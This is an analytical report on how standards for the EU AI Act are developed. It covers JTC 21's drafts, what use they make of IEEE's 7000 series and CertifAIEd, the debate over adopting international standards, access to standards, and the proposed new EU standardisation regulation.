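The JRC rated IEEE 7001 most highly on logging, but the evidence against its adoption is also strongest there. The normative references in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the sample of prEN 18229-1, are JTC 21's standards on quality and risk management and ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 24970, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that it was submitted to European enquiry in November 2025. An ISO/IEC document thus filled the gap for which the JRC had suggested IEEE 7001. The resemblance between the European draft's "levels of traceability" and IEEE's levels of transparency is too general to establish a link.

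JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283, instead of covering it in a general standard on trustworthiness. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a German draft edition, dated November 2026, that covers bias in data and bias from the design of algorithms. The summary refers to "unwanted" bias and its "treatment". Both words appear in the title of ISO/IEC TS 12791, SC 42's document on the subject, while IEEE prefers "unjustified" or "inappropriate" bias. The wording suggests that JTC 21 worked from the ISO/IEC text, but the draft may also include material from IEEE 7003 that the summary doesn't mention.

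Transparency and human oversight now have their own drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry for the transparency draft, gives only the draft's general scope. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the oversight draft was in German enquiry from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Neither entry lists the draft's references, so it is unclear whether either draft uses IEEE 7001.

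**Quality management.** The enquiry text of EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), has a full public bibliography. The only entry with IEEE's name is the joint standard on system life cycles. The bibliography also includes a Canadian standard on accessible AI, so the committee was willing to credit a body outside Europe other than ISO and IEC. An annex advises providers to consult affected people from the start of a project, much as IEEE 7000 does, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because such consultation is common well beyond IEEE.

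Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of JTC 21's major standards contains no document from the 7000 series, though the list is only a selection. It includes planned guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues, which could naturally refer to IEEE 7000. The guidelines match none of the ten topics in the Commission's request, so such a reference would probably have no legal effect under the Act.

At least one person has worked with both IEEE and JTC 21. Ansgar Koene chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7003, according to Horizon's *IEEE P7003 standard on algorithmic bias is published*, and 2024 slides from Danish Standards list Koene under JTC 21's Working Group 2. That group drafts the risk management standard, while Working Group 3 handles bias. JTC 21 therefore had access to knowledge of IEEE 7003, but this doesn't show that the committee used it.

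*IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (IEEE Standards Association, 2025) cites the JRC report as recognition of IEEE SA's AI work, but it too names no European standard that uses that work.

The public record contains no acknowledged use of the 7000 series in JTC 21's drafts for the Act. Timing is a likely reason. In 2023 IEEE was ahead of ISO and IEC on bias and logging, but SC 42 has since published documents on bias, transparency and explainability, and is working on others on logging and human oversight. JTC 21 can adopt these under existing agreements, but needs separate permission to use IEEE's texts. JTC 21 also chose to write several of the main standards itself.

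### CertifAIEd and the planned trust label

Companies can use IEEE's work without waiting for JTC 21. IEEE SA's voluntary CertifAIEd programme certifies AI products and trains assessors. By November 2024 it had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, according to IEEE Standards Association (2024).

The programme builds on the certification criteria that the JRC reviewed. The criteria list factors that promote a quality such as accountability, factors that undermine it, and the evidence an assessor should request. The accountability criteria did well on human oversight because they require evidence such as thresholds at which a person must step in. However, the reviewers found about half of them repetitive, vague or not directly relevant to the Act's requirements, and thought the scoring depended too much on the individual assessor. IEEE later added a procedure for choosing criteria according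 to a product's likely harms and benefits, which the JRC noted but did not assess in full.

In November 2024, IEEE SA and three partners published the Joint Specification V1.0, meant as the basis for an "AI Trust label". The partners were VDE, a German association for electrical engineering; Positive AI, a French industry association; and IRT SystemX, a French research institute. The specification combines CertifAIEd with VDE's and Positive AI's own frameworks. It grades a system on six principles, including transparency, human oversight and fairness, instead of giving a single pass or fail.

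IEEE SA says that the specification follows the Act's "recommendations", and calls CertifAIEd "compatible" with the Act. Even if these claims about content are right, a certificate or a high grade, like compliance with IEEE 7001, can serve as evidence but gives no presumption of conformity. IEEE's authorisation also does not make an assessor a notified body.

Grades also fit awkwardly with the Act, which requires a high-risk system to meet every applicable requirement. A high grade for transparency cannot make up for poor data governance, and a provider cannot tell from a middling grade whether its system meets the legal minimum.

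The partners gave the specification to IEEE to turn into a formal standard, P8000.1. IEEE's working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. It adds accountability as a seventh principle and covers systems inside and outside the high-risk category. IEEE's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* (2026) still lists P8000.1 as an active project, with no published standard.

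P8000.1 would let users select criteria to suit "regional norms, legal systems, and cultural values". This makes one method usable in many countries, but it raises the same difficulty as IEEE 7000. A rating would be useful evidence under the Act only if the assessor chose criteria that cover the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

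## Whether Europe should adopt international standards or write its own

JTC 21 uses some ISO and IEC texts but wrote its own standards on risk and quality management. People disagree about whether it should have relied more on international work and about which standards count as international.

### What counts as an international standard

EU law reserves the term "international standard" for standards from ISO, IEC and ITU. The World Trade Organization (WTO) does not name specific bodies, but in 2000 its committee on technical barriers to trade set out six principles for developing international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries.

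IEEE argues that its standards are international because its process follows these principles. The US government also judges a standard by its development process, not its publisher. One counter-argument is that the WTO agreement itself describes an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Individuals and companies from any country can join IEEE's work, but countries do not take part through national delegations as they do in ISO.

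The European Union also invokes the WTO in the preamble to its standardisation regulation, which bases the European system on principles "recognised by the World Trade Organisation", including openness, consensus and independence from special interests. However, the regulation doesn't use those principles to decide which outside bodies are international. Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, defends the narrower view in its *Feedback on the revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 & the Standardisation Strategy*. It wants European standards to align as closely as possible with those of ISO, IEC and ITU, and does not mention IEEE in that context.

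Whether a standard counts as international matters because the WTO's code of practice requires standards bodies to base their work on relevant international standards. They may depart from one that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because it gives too little protection. If IEEE 7001 counted as international, JTC 21 would need a reason not to use it. It would probably have one, since the draft that the JRC reviewed covered only some of the information that Article 13 of the AI Act requires.

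Article 40(3) of the Act similarly requires those who write the standards to take account of existing international AI standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". JTC 21 must therefore consider international standards, but it does not have to adopt them and can reject any that protect people too weakly.

### The case for adopting international standards

Europe can save time by adopting existing work from ISO and IEC, since writing a standard from scratch can take a long time. The JRC accepted this point in its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief also described JTC 21's difficulty agreeing on new projects and their scope, well before the committee missed its deadlines.

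Adopting an international standard saves time only if its text suits the law. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, in December 2023, about two and a half years before Europe had its own quality management standard. But the Commission had judged the international text unsuitable, so adopting it early would have given providers no presumption of conformity.

A company that sells the same hiring software in Germany, Japan and Canada would rather document it once, under one international standard. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, therefore wants harmonised standards to stay closely aligned with international ones. It also proposes collecting data on where harmonised standards originate and how closely they match international texts, which would give both sides of the debate better evidence.

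The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of the body that develops the internet's technical standards, made a related argument during the Commission's consultation on revising the standardisation regulation. It warned that separate European standards could fragment internet technology and make systems less able to work together (IAB, 2025).

The argument is weaker for most of the AI Act. Computers that follow different internet protocols may be unable to exchange data, but credit-scoring systems developed under different risk management standards can both work well because they don't need to communicate. Separate standards mainly add testing and paperwork, which can still be a serious burden for a small company.

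A common standard would also not make the laws the same. If providers in Canada and the EU must prove different things, a single standard must either cover both sets of requirements or leave one group of providers with more work.

**Much of the expertise lies outside Europe.** Many leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a committee that works through European national bodies draws on a narrower group of people than a global committee does. JTC 21 cited its experts' inexperience in drafting standards as one reason for its delays. The IAB argues that influence in a global standards organisation should depend on competence, not on a participant's country.

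Standards written with wider expertise can still be out of date. In 2024 the JRC found that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The Act also requires expertise in EU law. An engineer may know how to measure a difference in error rates between men and women without knowing when EU law treats that difference as discrimination.

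### The case for European standards

The JRC's main objection to relying on existing international standards is that much ISO/IEC work protects organisations, while the Act protects people. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects a small number of disabled applicants. If the company considers only its own objectives, it may rate the risk as low, because few people are affected and a lawsuit seems unlikely. The Act requires the provider to consider the harm to those applicants, who may lose the chance of a job.

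The difference affects which harms a provider looks for, which data it checks and when it can stop making improvements. The JRC added that a document containing only advice cannot give a presumption of conformity.

The JRC did not reject ISO/IEC work across the board. Its assessment varied by topic:

| Topic | The JRC's view of ISO/IEC work in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | It takes a very different approach to risk, so standards under other EU product safety laws can provide a reference |
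| Data | It leaves out several aspects, above all measures tailored to the risks a system poses to people |
| Transparency | It could be a solid foundation if a planned ISO/IEC taxonomy covered everything the Act requires |
| Robustness | It covers techniques for some types of AI system, and European standards can build on these |
| Cybersecurity | Some controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family apply to AI systems |

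The argument is therefore strong for risk management and data, but much weaker for technical methods, because a test of how an image recognition system handles blurred pictures, for example, can be useful whoever bears the risk. JTC 21's choices broadly fit this pattern, since it wrote its own risk management standard but relies on an ISO/IEC document for logging.

The objection also applies more to some outside bodies than to others. IEEE 7000 starts from the people a system may affect, although it leaves the choice of values to whoever applies the standard.

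**Rules on fundamental rights need European accountability.** A standard that the Commission cites in the Official Journal becomes part of EU law, so the people who write it have some influence over how the law protects rights. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants standards to remain technical tools that follow political decisions. It says the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it calls for a permanent multidisciplinary assessment team within the Commission.

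The EU can keep this kind of control without drafting the standards in Europe. The Commission can assess an adopted ISO text before citing it, just as it assesses one that JTC 21 wrote, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to either. European drafting makes problems easier to fix in practice. When the Commission's observers find one, JTC 21 can change its own draft, but changing an international text requires agreement from countries that have no duty to apply EU law.

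The European Commission has limited control even over a European draft. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the result against the law. But it also described standardisation as a private activity and said it had no power to interfere with the technical content of a draft that met the legal requirements. In a standard on bias, the choice of a statistical measure is technical content, yet it can determine which groups the standard protects.

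**Foreign companies should not write EU law.** Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said in October 2026 that Europe must set the rules "rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". The 2022 amendment left key decisions on requested standards to representatives of national standards bodies, which also limits foreign companies' direct influence.

Writing the standards in Europe does not keep foreign companies out, because their European subsidiaries can put forward experts through national standards bodies, and those experts can help draft the text. European companies may also have commercial reasons to want weak requirements. The public would therefore learn more about private influence by knowing who employs the experts than by knowing where the committee meets.

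### Can any standard certify respect for rights?

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that technical standards cannot be used to certify that a system respects fundamental rights. Their objection applies whether Europe adopts international standards or writes its own.

Credit scoring illustrates the difficulty. A standard can require a lender to compare approval rates for men and women, record the difference and investigate its cause. Whether the difference is lawful depends on why the lender uses a particular factor, whether a less harmful method was available and how much harm the applicants suffer. Courts weigh these questions case by case, so a standard cannot settle all of them in advance.

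If Gornet and Maxwell are right, moving the drafting from international to European bodies does not solve the problem. The draft on risk management from JTC 21, the European committee, still leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Standards can still help protect people's rights by requiring providers to consult the people affected, run particular tests and keep evidence that a court or regulator can examine later. The danger is that an authority treats a presumption of conformity, which it can rebut, as proof that the system respects those rights.

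### Who takes part, and who can find out

The argument for European accountability is also less convincing if the public cannot see who writes the standards. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the group that drafts the risk management standard. The Commission replied in August that its responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations.

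The group later complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. These would require consultants to name their clients and the committee to publish its minutes and working documents. The Commission pointed to other safeguards, such as the requirement in its standardisation request that CEN and CENELEC report every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.

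The European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing the standards are more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

International committees are not obviously better. ISO and IEC also work through national bodies, and SC 42's working documents are not public either. A European charity with no seat in JTC 21 would gain little if the drafting moved to SC 42.

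IEEE does better on disclosure, because its rules require participants to state their affiliation, including anyone who pays for them to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory wants much the same information from JTC 21's consultants. Still, open membership favours people whose employers give them time to attend, and IEEE is not accountable to European voters.

### Who can read the standards

CEN's and CENELEC's members sell standards, as do ISO and IEC. This became a legal problem in March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for them, and the Commission had refused, partly to protect copyright.

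The ruling makes adopting international standards harder. If the Commission cites a European standard that reproduces an ISO text, the public may gain free access to material that ISO sells elsewhere. ISO and IEC responded by suing the Commission in the EU's General Court. It is unclear whether that court has ruled.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reports in *Common Specifications* that copyright restrictions have already kept some standards from reaching the Commission. The Board warns that the Commission could face the same problem if it wrote common specifications itself. It would have to either leave out international standards, which would weaken global alignment, or reproduce them without payment and risk further legal disputes.

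Copyright therefore weakens the argument that adopting international standards saves time. A suitable ISO text may be ready, but a provider gains no presumption of conformity from it if ISO will not let the Commission use it.

IEEE has offered free copies of several 7000-series standards since 2023, so even a small company or a campaign group can read them. JTC 21 would still need a licence to copy from them and an agreement with IEEE on public access to the resulting text.

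### The proposed new standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and could use interim documents to support conformity while the full standards were unfinished. A new expert centre would coordinate policy.

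The proposal would also make free access part of the regulation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), dedicated repositories would hold the standards developed under EU law, so the public would no longer have to rely on individual requests. The summary of the proposal does not explain how ISO and IEC would recover lost sales.

The most important change for IEEE is that the Commission would make more use of external technical specifications under certain conditions, and would let other standards organisations contribute technical work when a need was urgent or highly specialised.

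*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, describes a broader change that would let the Commission address standardisation requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Both these "designated" organisations and the three European ones would have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. That would meet one of Corporate Europe Observatory's main demands.

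If this becomes law, IEEE could in principle receive a request from the Commission, which is impossible today. But neither account mentions IEEE or establishes that a body based in the United States would qualify. Whether a designated organisation could produce a harmonised standard is also unclear. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, treats designated organisations and "requests through common specifications" under one heading in its analysis. This may mean that the Commission would adopt their work as a common specification. IEEE's text could then support a presumption of conformity without IEEE becoming a European standardisation organisation.

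OpenForum Europe welcomes the proposal. Writing for the group in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) says the present system has not adapted enough to fast-moving technologies such as software. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ adds that organisations without formal recognition develop many of the most important IT standards. Both groups expect open-source communities to benefit.

CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but object to parts of the plan. According to Zazoom Social News' *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), they say that several elements could weaken the system and that Europe should strengthen it rather than fragment it. They defend a model that brings companies, public authorities and civil society together through national bodies. They have an institutional interest in keeping their position, but their concern has some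 substance, because definitions and tests could conflict if several organisations wrote standards for the same law.

German industry took a similar position. BDI's *Regulation (EU) No. 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* calls for targeted changes to the existing framework instead of a replacement. ANEC also preferred focused amendments and warned that faster procedures must not make the process less inclusive or transparent. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

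The IAB told the Commission that the internet standards body did not seek to become a European standardisation organisation, though it was open to developing standards relevant to EU law. The IAB asked for a simpler way to use internet standards in public procurement. In 2017 the Commission had approved 27 of the body's technologies for that purpose but did not identify the individual specifications, which buyers need to make their systems work together. IEEE could face the same difficulty if the Commission approved "transparency" in general instead of a particular edition of IEEE 7001.

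The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and can change it. Sweden's government was collecting comments on it in November, according to Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). The Commission's current request for AI standards expires in February 2027, and the first high-risk rules start to apply that December. The new regulation is therefore unlikely to give IEEE a role in the Act's first standards, but it could do so in later revisions.
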